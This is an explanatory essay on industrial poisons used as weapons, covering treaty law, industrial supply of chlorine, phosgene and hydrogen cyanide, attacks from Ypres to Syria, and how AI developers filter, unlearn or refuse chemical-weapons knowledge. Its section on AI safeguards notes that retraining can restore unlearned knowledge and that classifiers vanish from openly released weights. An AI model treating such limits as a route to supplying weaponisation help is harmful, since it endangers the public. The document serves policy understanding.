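# Toxic industrial chemicals as weapons and the removal of knowledge from AI models

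## Industrial chemicals, chemical weapons and what AI models learn

Chlorine is a poisonous gas that towns use to disinfect their drinking water. The same cylinder that supplies a waterworks can also serve as a weapon, and during the Syrian civil war, helicopters dropped chlorine on towns in barrel bombs. Because the gas is the same in both uses, chemical weapons are hard to define, and governments had to solve this problem when they negotiated a treaty on the subject. It is also a problem for the developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models, some of whom now try to keep knowledge of chemical weapons out of their models altogether.

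A toxic industrial chemical is a poisonous substance that companies make, store or ship in bulk for ordinary commercial purposes. The *Toxic Industrial Chemicals (TICs) Guide* from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, sorts the most common ones into high, medium and low hazard. The high-hazard group includes chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, as well as familiar products such as ammonia and sulfuric acid. According to *Toxic Industrial Chemical*, a guidance page from FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, these substances are so widely available that an accidental or deliberate release is potentially more likely than a release of a purpose-made warfare agent.

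Chlorine is used to make plastics and treat water, and it injures the lungs when inhaled. Phosgene, a gas used to make plastics and medicines, also damages the lungs, causing them to fill with fluid. Hydrogen cyanide is used to make plastics and the cyanide salts used in gold mining, and it kills by preventing the body's cells from using oxygen. In *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives chlorine and phosgene as examples of "choking agents" and hydrogen cyanide as an example of a "blood agent".

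### A weapon defined by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. By then, many substances with a history as weapons had become essential to industry, so the drafters could hardly ban the substances themselves and instead based the ban on purpose. Article II, in the OPCW's published text, defines a toxic chemical very broadly as any chemical, of any origin, whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. All such chemicals, and the precursors used to make them, count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention".

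That exception covers four kinds of purpose: peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control. The type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the purpose. A water company may therefore hold as much chlorine as it needs to treat water. An armed group that keeps a single cylinder of chlorine to use against its enemies possesses a chemical weapon, even if it never releases the gas.

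This rule is called the general purpose criterion. According to *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 post on the disarmament blog The Trench, it makes prohibition the default. A poison does not have to be on a list to be banned, and the ban already covers poisons that have not yet been invented.

The treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which people often mistake for its definition of a chemical weapon. The schedules are for verification, and they determine which chemicals governments report and where inspectors go. Under the criteria in the OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, Schedule 1 covers weapons and their close relatives that have little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and ingredients that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.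 Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make in large quantities. Its criteria also include past production, stockpiling or use as a weapon, high toxicity, and importance as an ingredient of other listed chemicals.

Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide clearly meet the criteria for Schedule 3. Armies used both in the First World War, both are highly toxic, and both have large commercial markets. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists them among the schedule's four toxic chemicals; the other thirteen entries are precursors.

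Governments have fairly light duties for Schedule 3 chemicals. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty text, requires a government to declare each plant site with a plant that made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the past calendar year, or that expects to in the next. The declaration gives the site's location, the purpose of production and the output, the last only as a range. Inspections apply only above 200 tonnes. Inspectors give at least 120 hours' notice and normally stay no longer than a day, and their particular aim is to confirm that the site contains no Schedule 1 chemical. At a phosgene plant, for example, they check for chemicals such as sarin, since phosgene is expected there.

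The 30-tonne rule applies to producers, so a factory that only buys and uses up phosgene does not have to declare its site under that rule. In its guidance to companies, the UK government (2025) uses the same threshold and warns that producers of mixtures containing more than 30% of a Schedule 3 chemical may also have to make a declaration.

Chlorine is on none of the three schedules, although on a plain reading of the criteria it seems to qualify for Schedule 3 at least as well as phosgene does, since it was the agent of the first major gas attack of the First World War. It was left off partly because so much is made, traded and used around the world that reporting and inspection would have been unworkable. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the European Union's institute for security studies (EUISS), puts world production in 2012 at more than 59 million tonnes,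 nearly two million times the amount that triggers a declaration for a single Schedule 3 site. The negotiators also misjudged the risk; according to The Trench, none of them in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed that anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again.

The omission has limited legal effect. The annex that contains the schedules states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", and the OPCW has investigated and confirmed chlorine attacks in Syria although the gas is unlisted. Governments must also ensure that people within their territory use toxic chemicals, listed or not, only for permitted purposes. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives chlorine as its example of an unlisted chemical of security concern.

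EUISS notes, however, that Russia tends to treat the ban as limited to the chemicals listed in the treaty's schedules, though it did not do so during the negotiations. Article II gives that reading little support, because its broad definition of a toxic chemical would serve almost no purpose if the ban covered only the listed chemicals.

### How a language model acquires knowledge

The general purpose criterion works because investigators can ask, case by case, what someone intended to do with a chemical. But AI developers must make some decisions during training, before anyone has asked the model anything.

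A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it. The raw material is an enormous collection of documents, many of them from the internet, which software breaks into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. During training the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Given "Chlorine is a greenish-yellow", a well-trained model puts a high probability on "gas". If the token that actually follows had a low probability, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its internal units, so that the right token will score higher next time. The probability of a whole passage of *n* tokens is a product:

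P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, and training raises the product across the entire collection. This first stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

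A language model learns facts because they help it predict text, without anyone entering them. For example, a model that has learned what chlorine does to the lungs will predict the next line of a safety sheet better than one that has not. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) defines a model's knowledge as a capability to produce factual output about the real world. The model answers a question based on the probability of an answer given that question, and it has no entry for chlorine that an engineer could look up and delete.

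*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed one model, OLMo-7B, through its pretraining and found that the more often a fact appeared in the training text, the more likely the model was to recall it correctly, whatever the language. English versions of some rarer facts helped the model recall them in other languages, but this effect was small and mostly limited to facts about named people, places and the like.

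Rare facts still leave a trace in a model, though a weaker one. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses the term "latent knowledge" for facts that a model does not reliably give when it always picks the most probable token, but does give when researchers sample its answers with some randomness. One wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a fact. The basic dangers of chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide are more common facts, found in textbooks, safety sheets and histories of the First World War, so a model trained on ordinary text probably holds them firmly.

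After pretraining, developers turn the raw model into a usable assistant through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers, and use ratings to reward some answers and penalise others.

### Removing knowledge and governing its use

Developers who worry about chemical weapons can intervene at several points in this process. The earliest is pretraining filtering, which means deleting selected documents or words from the training text before the model learns from it. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes how developers find this material with keyword lists or with automated classifiers that recognise, for instance, text about weapons development. The reasoning is that an attacker should find it much harder to draw harmful behaviour out of a model that could not learn something dangerous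 in pretraining, a hypothesis that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) set out to test on models with openly available weights. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse such techniques, notes that a model can still produce the missing information if later training or the text it is given supplies what was left out.

Unlearning means changing a model after pretraining so that it no longer shows knowledge it had acquired. Developers may train the model on text meant to overwrite particular facts, or alter how it stores and retrieves them internally. Bengio and colleagues describe unlearning algorithms as actively suppressing harmful capabilities, and a suppressed fact may still be in the model. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that modest retraining may restore unlearned knowledge, and that a model may also infer it again from related facts.

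Refusal training, by contrast, teaches a model to decline certain requests without removing the underlying knowledge. It typically uses examples of refusals and rewards the model for declining when appropriate. A model trained this way can retain a full account of phosgene poisoning, explain the symptoms to a nurse, and refuse to help someone poison a neighbour, though it may not reliably tell the two requests apart.

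A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It does not change the main model, so a company can revise the classifier without retraining anything else. However, the classifier protects only the company's own service. If the company publishes the main model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifier.

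Pretraining filtering and unlearning aim to remove knowledge, while refusal training and safeguard classifiers govern its use. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction, placing filtering and unlearning under "capability limitation" and refusals and classifiers under other headings. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, instead sorts safeguards by where they operate. It groups filtering with post-training techniques as work on the model itself, and assigns monitoring and access control to the deployment stage. GovAI's grouping is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but the first distinction matters more for chlorine because a model with refusal training still contains knowledge of the chemistry.

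A filter is roughly like one of the treaty's schedules, because somebody decides in advance what it covers, without considering any particular user. Refusals and classifiers are closer to the general purpose criterion, because they respond to a specific request and to whatever it reveals about the person's purpose, which is usually much less than an investigator can learn from an attack.

Removing knowledge from models still has influential support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes shared pretraining filters and tamper-resistant unlearning among its research priorities for biological and chemical security. Removal is attractive largely because people can retrain and run openly released models without company oversight. According to the Consensus, careful filtering of the training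 data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to strip out of such a model.

It is fairly clear what a filter should look for with a nerve agent such as sarin, which has almost no peaceful use. An attacker would have to make it, and that takes specialised knowledge that few other people need. Chlorine, by contrast, comes ready-made. EUISS uses the term "opportunistic use" for attacks with industrial poisons in which the attackers neither develop nor produce a weapon, and in such cases there is no recipe to delete. A model will certainly contain hazard information, meaning facts about how a chemical harms people and how to prevent or treat that harm, and a great deal of ordinary industrial chemistry. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, but water engineers, plant operators and paramedics rely on the broad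 domain in this case. The proper target would have to be narrower, namely weaponisation knowledge, or how to turn a toxic chemical into a means of deliberate harm. It is an open question how much of that knowledge there is to remove when the chemical is an ordinary product, and whether any of it can be separated from what those workers need.

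## What industry does with chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide

How many people need to know about a poisonous chemical depends largely on how far it is shipped. Chlorine producers sell part of their output to waterworks and other factories, so people outside the chemical industry also handle the gas. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide rarely leave the site where they are made. Most people encounter only products made using them, such as mattresses, safety glasses and nylon clothing, which don't contain either chemical.

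### Chlorine

Chlor-alkali plants make chlorine from salt, water and electricity, along with caustic soda (sodium hydroxide) and hydrogen. *Rethinking Chlorine*, a 2025 review, puts world demand at about 100 million tonnes in 2023. The figures are fairly similar in *Sustainable synthesis of fine chemicals and polymers using industrial chlorine chemistry* (89 million tonnes for 2018) and *Bernoulli's principle-mediated Cl2 electrosynthesis* (more than 90 million tonnes a year up to 2024). Older briefings on chlorine as a weapon use much lower numbers. Brodsky, in *Industrial Chemicals as Weapons*, gave 55 million tonnes in 2007, and the EUISS figure for 2012 was only slightly higher. Output has certainly grown since then, but a rise of 30 million tonnes between 2012 and 2018 is steep enough to suggest that the sources did not all count the same thing.

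Northeast Asia has 57% of world chlor-alkali capacity, according to the commodity-price firm Argus (2025). European plants made just under 7.8 million tonnes of chlorine in 2025, about 3% less than in 2024, according to the European producers' association Euro Chlor (*December 2025 Chlorine production*).

The largest use of chlorine is in making polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic in water pipes, window frames and blood bags. Manufacturers turn chlorine into ethylene dichloride, then vinyl chloride, then PVC. This process uses more than a third of the world's chlorine, according to a 2023 summary by the market-data company S&P Global. Other organic chemicals used more than a quarter in 2022, while inorganic chemicals, paper and water treatment together used about 10%.

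Water treatment is the best-known use of chlorine, but a small one. Waterworks add either chlorine itself or a disinfectant made from it, such as sodium hypochlorite (bleach) or calcium hypochlorite. In *Impact of EPA's Proposed Asbestos-Diaphragm Chlor-Alkali Rulemaking*, Kreuz, Kovics and colleagues (2022) forecast that US towns would add 209,000 tonnes of elemental chlorine directly to drinking water in 2022, under 2% of the 11.4 million tonnes they expected the country to produce. They estimated that construction products took 5.3 million tonnes in 2021.

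Medicines use little chlorine by weight, but *Rethinking Chlorine* estimates that more than 90% of all pharmaceuticals either contain chlorine or require it, or a chemical derived from it, at some point in their manufacture. Its examples include the anaesthetic ketamine and the antiseptic chlorhexidine. The review also estimates that more than half of all industrial chemicals and polymers rely on chlorine chemistry. The same two percentages appear in *Why Europe Needs Local Production of Chlorine* (2026), a leaflet in which Euro Chlor asks governments to protect European plants. Because both percentages count any involvement of chlorine at any stage, they are a better guide to how widely chlorine chemistry is used than to how much chlorine each product needs.

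Most chlorine never travels by road or rail. Kreuz and colleagues distinguish captive chlorine, which is used at the facility that made it, from merchant chlorine, which is sold and transferred to a buyer. Their 2022 forecast for the United States was 7.8 million tonnes captive (68%) and 3.6 million tonnes merchant (32%). The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Chlorine Supply Chain* (2022) takes its split from the same study, so it is not a separate estimate. Some merchant chlorine moves by pipeline, so the share that goes by rail is smaller than 32%. Brodsky put rail shipments at almost 3 million of about 12 million tons in the mid-2000s. In China, Argus describes about 75% of current chlorine capacity as "integrated", which appears to mean that it feeds derivatives made by the same producers.

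Very little chlorine is traded internationally. In 2021, the five largest exporters shipped a total of 411,000 tonnes, according to the trade figures in the EPA profile. That is less than 0.5% of world output.

Euro Chlor's *Why Chlorine cannot be stored in large amounts* (2026) explains why companies prefer to use chlorine where they make it. The gas is toxic and heavier than air, it needs pressure vessels made of specific materials, and European law imposes more duties on sites that store more of it. EU guidance recommends that producers either build their plants close to customers or immediately convert the chlorine into something else. Euro Chlor concludes that chlorine "cannot be readily transported long distances", though it is partly arguing for keeping production in Europe. The EPA says long-distance deliveries are often necessary in the United States because many producers are on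 the Gulf Coast and customers are spread across the country.

### Phosgene

Phosgene is made from chlorine and used almost entirely as an intermediate, a chemical made to be turned into something else. Its main use is to make isocyanates, which are then made into polyurethane. One isocyanate, MDI, goes mostly into rigid foam for insulating buildings and refrigerators. Another, TDI, goes into the flexible foam in furniture. Phosgene is also used to make polycarbonate, the clear, tough plastic in car headlights and protective helmets.

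According to S&P Global, 55% of the world's phosgene in 2021 went into making MDI and its close variants, 27% into TDI and 13% into polycarbonate. The remaining 5% went to all other uses, including the intermediates for medicines and farm chemicals that the American Chemistry Council's *Phosgene* lists. A drug company may need only a small amount of phosgene, while a foam manufacturer makes it by the thousand tonnes, but the drug company's chemists still need to understand it.

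World tonnage is less certain than for chlorine. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, describes US production as "several million tons". S&P Global puts mainland China at 39% of world demand and Western Europe at about 21%, which leaves at most 40% for the United States. If "several" means at least three, world output is about seven million tonnes or more. This is a rough lower limit, and the figures behind it may come from different years.

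It is much clearer where phosgene goes, because S&P Global states that producers make it at the plant that uses it. Phosgene has no merchant trade comparable to chlorine's. Three firms, Covestro, Yantai Wanhua and BASF, have 64% of world production capacity. A few large employers therefore train many of the people who work with phosgene in bulk, while chlorine workers include staff at small waterworks with a few cylinders.

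### Hydrogen cyanide

Hydrogen cyanide output is far smaller. GII's *Hydrogen Cyanide*, the sales summary of a commercial market report, estimates it at 2.43 million tonnes in 2025. This is weak evidence for an exact figure, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

The largest use of hydrogen cyanide is in making nylon. Manufacturers use it to make adiponitrile, convert most of that into hexamethylenediamine, and use this to make nylon 66 for fibres and moulded plastic parts. Only a few countries produce adiponitrile, among them the United States and France, according to S&P Global's *Hexamethylenediamine-Adiponitrile* (2025). Manufacturers also use hydrogen cyanide to make acetone cyanohydrin, which they convert into methyl methacrylate, the building block of acrylic plastics and an ingredient of coatings.

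Gold mining uses a cyanide salt instead of the gas. Gold and silver processing uses about 80% of the world's sodium cyanide, and close to 90% in North America, according to S&P Global's *Sodium Cyanide* (2024). Unlike the salt, hydrogen cyanide is extremely difficult to store or transport, so producers use most of it on site and keep stocks to a minimum. S&P Global found no international trade in hydrogen cyanide in 2020. A mine can therefore depend on hydrogen cyanide made in another country while receiving only the salt.

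### When a chemical is embedded

People often call these chemicals "embedded" in the economy. Here, a chemical is embedded in an activity if the activity, as now practiced, would fail without it and no replacement already works at the scale required. The finished product need not contain the chemical. Euro Chlor's *What other uses does chlorine have?* points out that manufacturers use chlorine chemistry to make polyurethane shoe soles and polycarbonate headlights, although no chlorine remains in either material.

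An industry merely tolerates a chemical when it could switch to a replacement already in commercial use but hasn't because switching would be expensive or slow. The same chemical can be necessary for one use and merely tolerated in another.

PVC is the clearest case of dependence because chlorine is part of the plastic, although builders can choose pipes made of other materials. Polyurethane is almost as dependent on phosgene, which is used to make its isocyanate ingredients. Isocyanates account for more than four-fifths of all phosgene use, and the American Chemistry Council calls phosgene essential to the products made from them. The council is an interested party, but S&P Global's account of the market also suggests this dependence, since the only shift to phosgene-free production it describes is in polycarbonate.

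Polycarbonate makers come closer to tolerating phosgene than depending on it. Phosgene-free plants already operate, especially in Asia, so S&P Global expects phosgene consumption there to grow more slowly than polycarbonate output. Acrylics makers can similarly avoid hydrogen cyanide by making methyl methacrylate from ethylene, though building such a plant is extremely expensive. Nylon 66 makers probably depend more on hydrogen cyanide, since demand for it to make adiponitrile closely follows the nylon market.

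A town's waterworks can often replace its cylinders of chlorine gas with bleach, so it does not need the gas itself. But bleach is made from chlorine, so a town that switches still depends on a chlorine plant somewhere else.

Prices offer some evidence of how much industry depends on chlorine. After storms, equipment failures and plant closures, the US price of chlorine rose by 353% between the third quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2022, according to Kreuz and colleagues. If buyers could easily have replaced chlorine, many should have switched. Kreuz and colleagues instead confirmed that at least one maker of chlorine derivatives had suspended operations because it could no longer make a profit. However, one company is a small sample, and two years is a short time to rebuild a factory. The EPA also received reports from water systems in twelve states that their allocations of chlorine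 or bleach had been reduced.

### Who has to know what

The definition also applies to knowledge. A fact about chlorine is embedded in a job if someone who had never learned it, and had no other guidance, could not do the job properly. The table lists the main groups who rely on such facts and the texts that usually supply them. A safety data sheet, which appears in several rows, is the standard document in which a supplier describes a chemical's hazards and the precautions it requires.

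| Who | What they need to know | Where they usually find it |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineers | How the chemical behaves inside equipment, which materials withstand it, how to keep stocks small | Textbooks, patents, industry guidelines, accident reports |
| Plant operators | Normal running, alarms, signs of a leak, protective equipment | Training manuals, safety data sheets, accident reports |
| Waterworks staff | How to store containers, set the dose and respond if gas escapes | Training manuals, suppliers' guides, safety data sheets |
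| Gold and silver miners | Safe handling of sodium cyanide, early signs of poisoning | Site procedures, safety data sheets |
| Medicinal chemists | Which intermediates need chlorine or phosgene, and what might replace them | Patents, journal articles, textbooks |
| Hazardous-materials (hazmat) crews | How to identify the chemical, whom to move and what to wear | Emergency guides, training manuals, accident reports |
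| Physicians | How each poison injures the body, how symptoms develop, how to treat them | Medical textbooks, case reports, toxicological profiles |

These groups need different depths of knowledge. A physician who treats someone exposed to phosgene needs to know about lung injury but not how a foam plant works. A medicinal chemist may need detailed chemistry but almost nothing about evacuating a neighbourhood. A process engineer needs much of both, because a plant's design depends on what would happen if some of its contents leaked.

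A single text can cover material from more than one profession. A patent must explain an invention well enough for a skilled reader to repeat it, so a patent on a new medicine may describe the use of a hazardous intermediate. An accident report has to explain how the gas escaped so that engineers can learn from it. The emergency-response chapter of the American Chemistry Council's *Phosgene Safe Practice Guidelines* (2022) covers the site plan, mutual aid and planning for a release that spreads beyond the site. Both plant managers and outside responders need that chapter.

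Government references combine subjects in the same way. The toxicological profile of chlorine by ATSDR, the US agency for toxic substances, has a section on the gas's industrial uses and the share that goes into each. The EPA's profile, which is about supply, also explains in one sentence that chlorine's corrosiveness and reactivity determine how companies can transport it. Even Brodsky's brief on chlorine as a weapon names three best-selling medicines whose production involves chlorine chemistry. Because the brief also contains a history of attacks, anyone filtering whole documents would have to keep or discard that history and the industrial information together.

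Editors could work passage by passage instead of document by document. This would be better because it would separate Brodsky's paragraph on medicines from his paragraphs on warfare. It would not help with the EPA's sentence on transport, where the hazard is the reason for the rule.

### A training course without the hazards

A hypothetical introductory course for new staff at a waterworks that uses chlorine gas has eight lessons. An editor deletes every passage about toxicity, storage or leaks.

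| Lesson | What remains |
|---|---|
| Why towns disinfect water | Nearly everything |
| Measuring and adjusting the dose | Nearly everything, apart from safety checks on the equipment |
| How chlorine affects the body | Nothing |
| Reading labels and safety data sheets | The product's name and supplier |
| Receiving and storing containers | A delivery schedule |
| Gas detectors and breathing protection | Nothing of use |
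| Leaks, evacuation and first aid | Nothing |
| Records and legal duties | Water-quality and purchasing records |

The edited course leaves out most of the lessons that make working with chlorine safe. A trainee who took it could explain why the town adds chlorine to its water and could probably set the dose, but would not know that the gas can kill, what an alarm means or when to leave the building.

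The legal lesson is harder to teach without hazard information, because the rules are based on the hazard. Under the EU's labelling regulation, as Euro Chlor describes it, chlorine carries the statement "fatal if inhaled", and such statements lead to requirements for handling, storage, worker protection and emergency response. The Seveso Directive, the EU's law on major industrial accidents, imposes planning and reporting duties on sites that store at least 10 tonnes of chlorine, and stricter duties from 25 tonnes. Without the toxicity and storage figures, a trainee could still learn that inspectors visit some sites, but not why those sites are chosen.

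The deletion also damages the part of the course about clean water. According to the EPA, properly stored liquefied chlorine keeps for about six to twelve months and may lose effectiveness after that. A supervisor needs to know this to make sure the water is safe to drink. The fact has nothing to do with poisoning, but it disappears with the rest of the storage lesson.

No competent developer would apply so crude a rule to an AI model's training text, and deleting a passage from that text would leave the waterworks' manual intact. But the model would be less able to help the person reading the manual. If every course in its training text had been edited this way, it could help a trainee with a dosing calculation but might fail to explain why the gas detector had gone off. It might learn some of the missing facts from other documents, but only where the editor had failed to delete them.

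A more careful editor, who removed weaponisation knowledge and left hazard information alone, would find hardly anything to cut from this course. It teaches people to keep chlorine inside its container and to get away if it escapes, and it has no lesson on using the gas against anyone. Its most useful fact for an attacker is that chlorine is poisonous, which is also the first thing a new operator has to learn.

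## How these chemicals have been used as weapons

Chemists have known that chlorine is poisonous since Carl Wilhelm Scheele first made it in 1774. During the American Civil War, a New York schoolteacher named John Doughty proposed it as a weapon to the War Department, which did nothing. Another fifty years passed before an army used the gas on a large scale. That delay is a reason to doubt the common assumption that a lack of chemical knowledge is the main thing holding attackers back.

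### The First World War and after

On 22 April 1915, German troops released more than 150 tonnes of chlorine against unprotected French and North African soldiers near the Belgian town of Ypres. Those who could run fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but Germany had not brought up enough reserves to exploit it. Allied accounts at the time gave 5,000 dead, but most later historians put the number nearer 1,000.

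Germany's dye industry, the largest in the world, already made chlorine in bulk and knew how to store and ship it. The attack did draw on expertise, since the chemist Fritz Haber organised it. But his unit waited weeks for suitable weather, and some German commanders disliked the plan. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria warned that the Allies would soon use gas too. Britain did so at Loos in September 1915, where some of the gas drifted back over British troops. Britain had more trouble with supply than Germany, because only one British company could provide liquid chlorine at the start.

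Both sides then turned to phosgene, which is more toxic than chlorine. Germany used it against British troops near Ypres in December 1915, causing about 1,000 casualties, of whom 120 died. By a commonly cited estimate, phosgene and a close chemical relative caused more than four-fifths of the war's roughly 90,000 gas deaths. These totals are uncertain, partly because many soldiers died of gas injuries after leaving the front. Gas caused only about 1% of the war's military deaths.

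France used hydrogen cyanide from 1916, with disappointing results. Its worst use came a generation later, when the SS murdered prisoners at Auschwitz with Zyklon B, a commercial pesticide that gave off hydrogen cyanide. The SS bought it from the pesticide's usual suppliers and used it in gas chambers that the victims could not escape. About 1.1 million people died at the camp, most of them in the gas chambers.

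### Armed groups in Sri Lanka and Iraq

The Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, attacked an army camp at East Kiran in June 1990 with chlorine from a nearby paper mill. The gas injured more than 60 soldiers, and some of it blew back over the Tigers' own fighters. The group fought for another nineteen years without making chlorine a regular weapon, although it was willing to use other brutal methods.

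In Iraq, insurgents linked to al-Qaeda added chlorine to a series of vehicle bombs between October 2006 and mid-2007. The worst day for gas injuries was probably 16 March 2007, when three bombings in Anbar province made about 350 people ill and killed two police officers. Other bombings in the series killed far more people, but US officials attributed most of those deaths to the explosives. The chlorine spread fear and sent many people to hospital, but it seems to have added few deaths.

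The attackers took some of their chlorine from the water industry, so US and Iraqi forces tightened control over stocks and shipments. The bombings stopped within months, though the insurgents were also losing ground in Anbar for other reasons. The restrictions also delayed chlorine meant for drinking water. When cholera broke out in Iraq later in 2007, officials were holding a shipment at the Jordanian border because of security fears.

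### Chlorine in the Syrian civil war

Syria has by far the longest record of chlorine attacks. The Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted at least 336 chemical attacks there between December 2012 and January 2019. It attributed 98% of them to government forces and the rest to the Islamic State group. About nine in ten of the government's attacks used chlorine. Official investigators examined far fewer incidents, but in much more detail.

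In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint inquiry with the OPCW to identify those responsible. *Letter dated 24 August 2016 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2016) gave the Council the inquiry's findings on nine cases, eight of which involved chlorine or a chlorine compound. The inquiry found enough evidence to name an attacker in only two of the eight. In Talmenes, on 21 April 2014, a government helicopter dropped a device that released a toxic substance. The inquiry could not determine the number of patients but concluded that the substance had affected many people. In Sarmin, on 16 March 2015, a government helicopter hit a house, and a gas with the characteristics of chlorine killed all six members of the family inside.

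The inquiry came close to a conclusion in three other chlorine cases. It later attributed one of them to the government as well, an attack on Qmenas on the same day as the Sarmin attack.

The deadliest confirmed chlorine attack took place in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018, during an offensive to retake the city. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which the organisation's member states had authorised, found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on residential buildings (OPCW, 2023). Gas from one cylinder killed 43 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more. Gas from the other mildly affected the first people to reach it. "Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for international fact-finding bodies and is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

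### The objections of Syria and Russia

The Syrian government of the time denied the allegations. Its ambassador to the UN, Ja'afari (2016), replied to the joint inquiry in *Letter dated 10 October 2016 from the Permanent Representative*, arguing that chlorine was an antiquated weapon, far less effective than conventional explosives, and that the army had lost important positions without using it. He wrote that the small number of victims was inconsistent with the use of chemical weapons, and that armed groups held two chlorine plants, had captured helicopters, and had a motive to stage attacks and blame the government. He also objected that the investigators had not visited the sites, that nobody had collected the samples under proper control, and that the findings met only the lowest of the inquiry's three standards of evidence.

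Some of this was true, and the inquiry had already acknowledged much of it. Its investigators could not reach the sites because of the fighting. They found that people had moved or removed remnants, and that some of the footage showed other places or other explosions. They set aside the evidence they could not verify, which is largely why they named an attacker in so few cases. "Sufficient evidence" was their lowest standard, though they defined it as credible and reliable evidence that a party was involved.

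The argument about captured helicopters is weaker. The government told the inquiry that it had left fifteen helicopters behind at one airbase, nine of them working. The inquiry found no evidence that any armed group had flown one at the relevant times and places, and it noted that Syrian air defences would very probably have detected or destroyed such an aircraft. The government did not provide the flight logs that the inquiry repeatedly requested. It said none of its aircraft had flown on the day of the Sarmin attack, but other sources confirmed the helicopter flights that witnesses described. It blamed the Talmenes attack on a projectile fired from the ground, but the damage to the building did not fit that explanation.

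Russia, the government's main ally, questioned the inquiry's methods and vetoed its renewal in late 2017. It then argued that only the Security Council, not the OPCW's members, had the right to create a team to assign responsibility. The member states created the team under a treaty article that makes their conference responsible for overseeing compliance. The team establishes facts that the OPCW's governing bodies and the courts may use, but it cannot make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty.

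Russia and Syria both said the Douma attack was staged. Their claim gained some support in 2019 from a leaked assessment in which an OPCW engineer judged it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. When the OPCW first reported its technical findings in March 2019, Syria rejected them "in their entirety", according to Shephard Media's *Syrian government rejects watchdog report on deadly chlorine attack*. The OPCW's identification team later re-examined the staging theory. It reviewed the earlier expert assessments, commissioned drop trials and gas modelling, and considered data on 70 samples and statements from 66 witnesses. It also pursued the scenarios that Syria and other states had suggested, but obtained no concrete information to support them. The lack of site visits was a real limitation of the investigation. Syria complained about it, but had itself refused to let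 the team visit.

### Why chlorine attacks outlasted the stockpile

In August 2013, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. Under pressure from the United States and Russia, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared a stockpile. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. Almost 90% of the attacks in the Global Public Policy Institute's count came after Ghouta. The attack on Talmenes took place while ships were still collecting the declared stockpile.

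Removing Syria's stockpile could not have stopped these attacks, because chlorine was never part of it. The treaty bans chlorine only when it is intended for use as a weapon, so Syria could lawfully keep it to treat drinking water.

Syria also concealed some of its chemical weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, the OPCW has never been able to confirm that Syria's declaration of these weapons was complete. Government forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Hidden stocks explain the sarin attacks much better than the chlorine attacks, because Syria did not need to hide its chlorine.

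Weak penalties probably mattered too. The United States launched airstrikes after the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma, but years of smaller chlorine attacks had brought no comparable response. Syria lost its voting rights at the OPCW only in 2021, a sanction Rudaw describes as the first of its kind.

The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR, 2026) summarises the OPCW team's view that government forces used chlorine to intimidate people and impose control, despite its limited direct military effect. Ja'afari's military argument does not account for this purpose. If fear was the aim, a small number of victims is not evidence that an attack was staged.

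### The evidence since the fall of Assad

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later, the OPCW's director-general led a delegation to Damascus. It included a member of the identification team, which had never before had anyone on Syrian territory. The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised the investigators full access, and in September 2025 Syrian officials gave them documents about an attack under investigation.

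That attack was on Kafr Zeita, a town north of Hama, on 1 October 2016. In its fifth attribution report, issued in January 2026, the OPCW (2026) concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder there while government forces were trying to halt an opposition advance. Nobody died, but the team identified 62 people with symptoms, 35 of whom were treated in hospital. The investigators still did not visit the site, because of security and logistical problems and because they expected to learn little from it after so many years.

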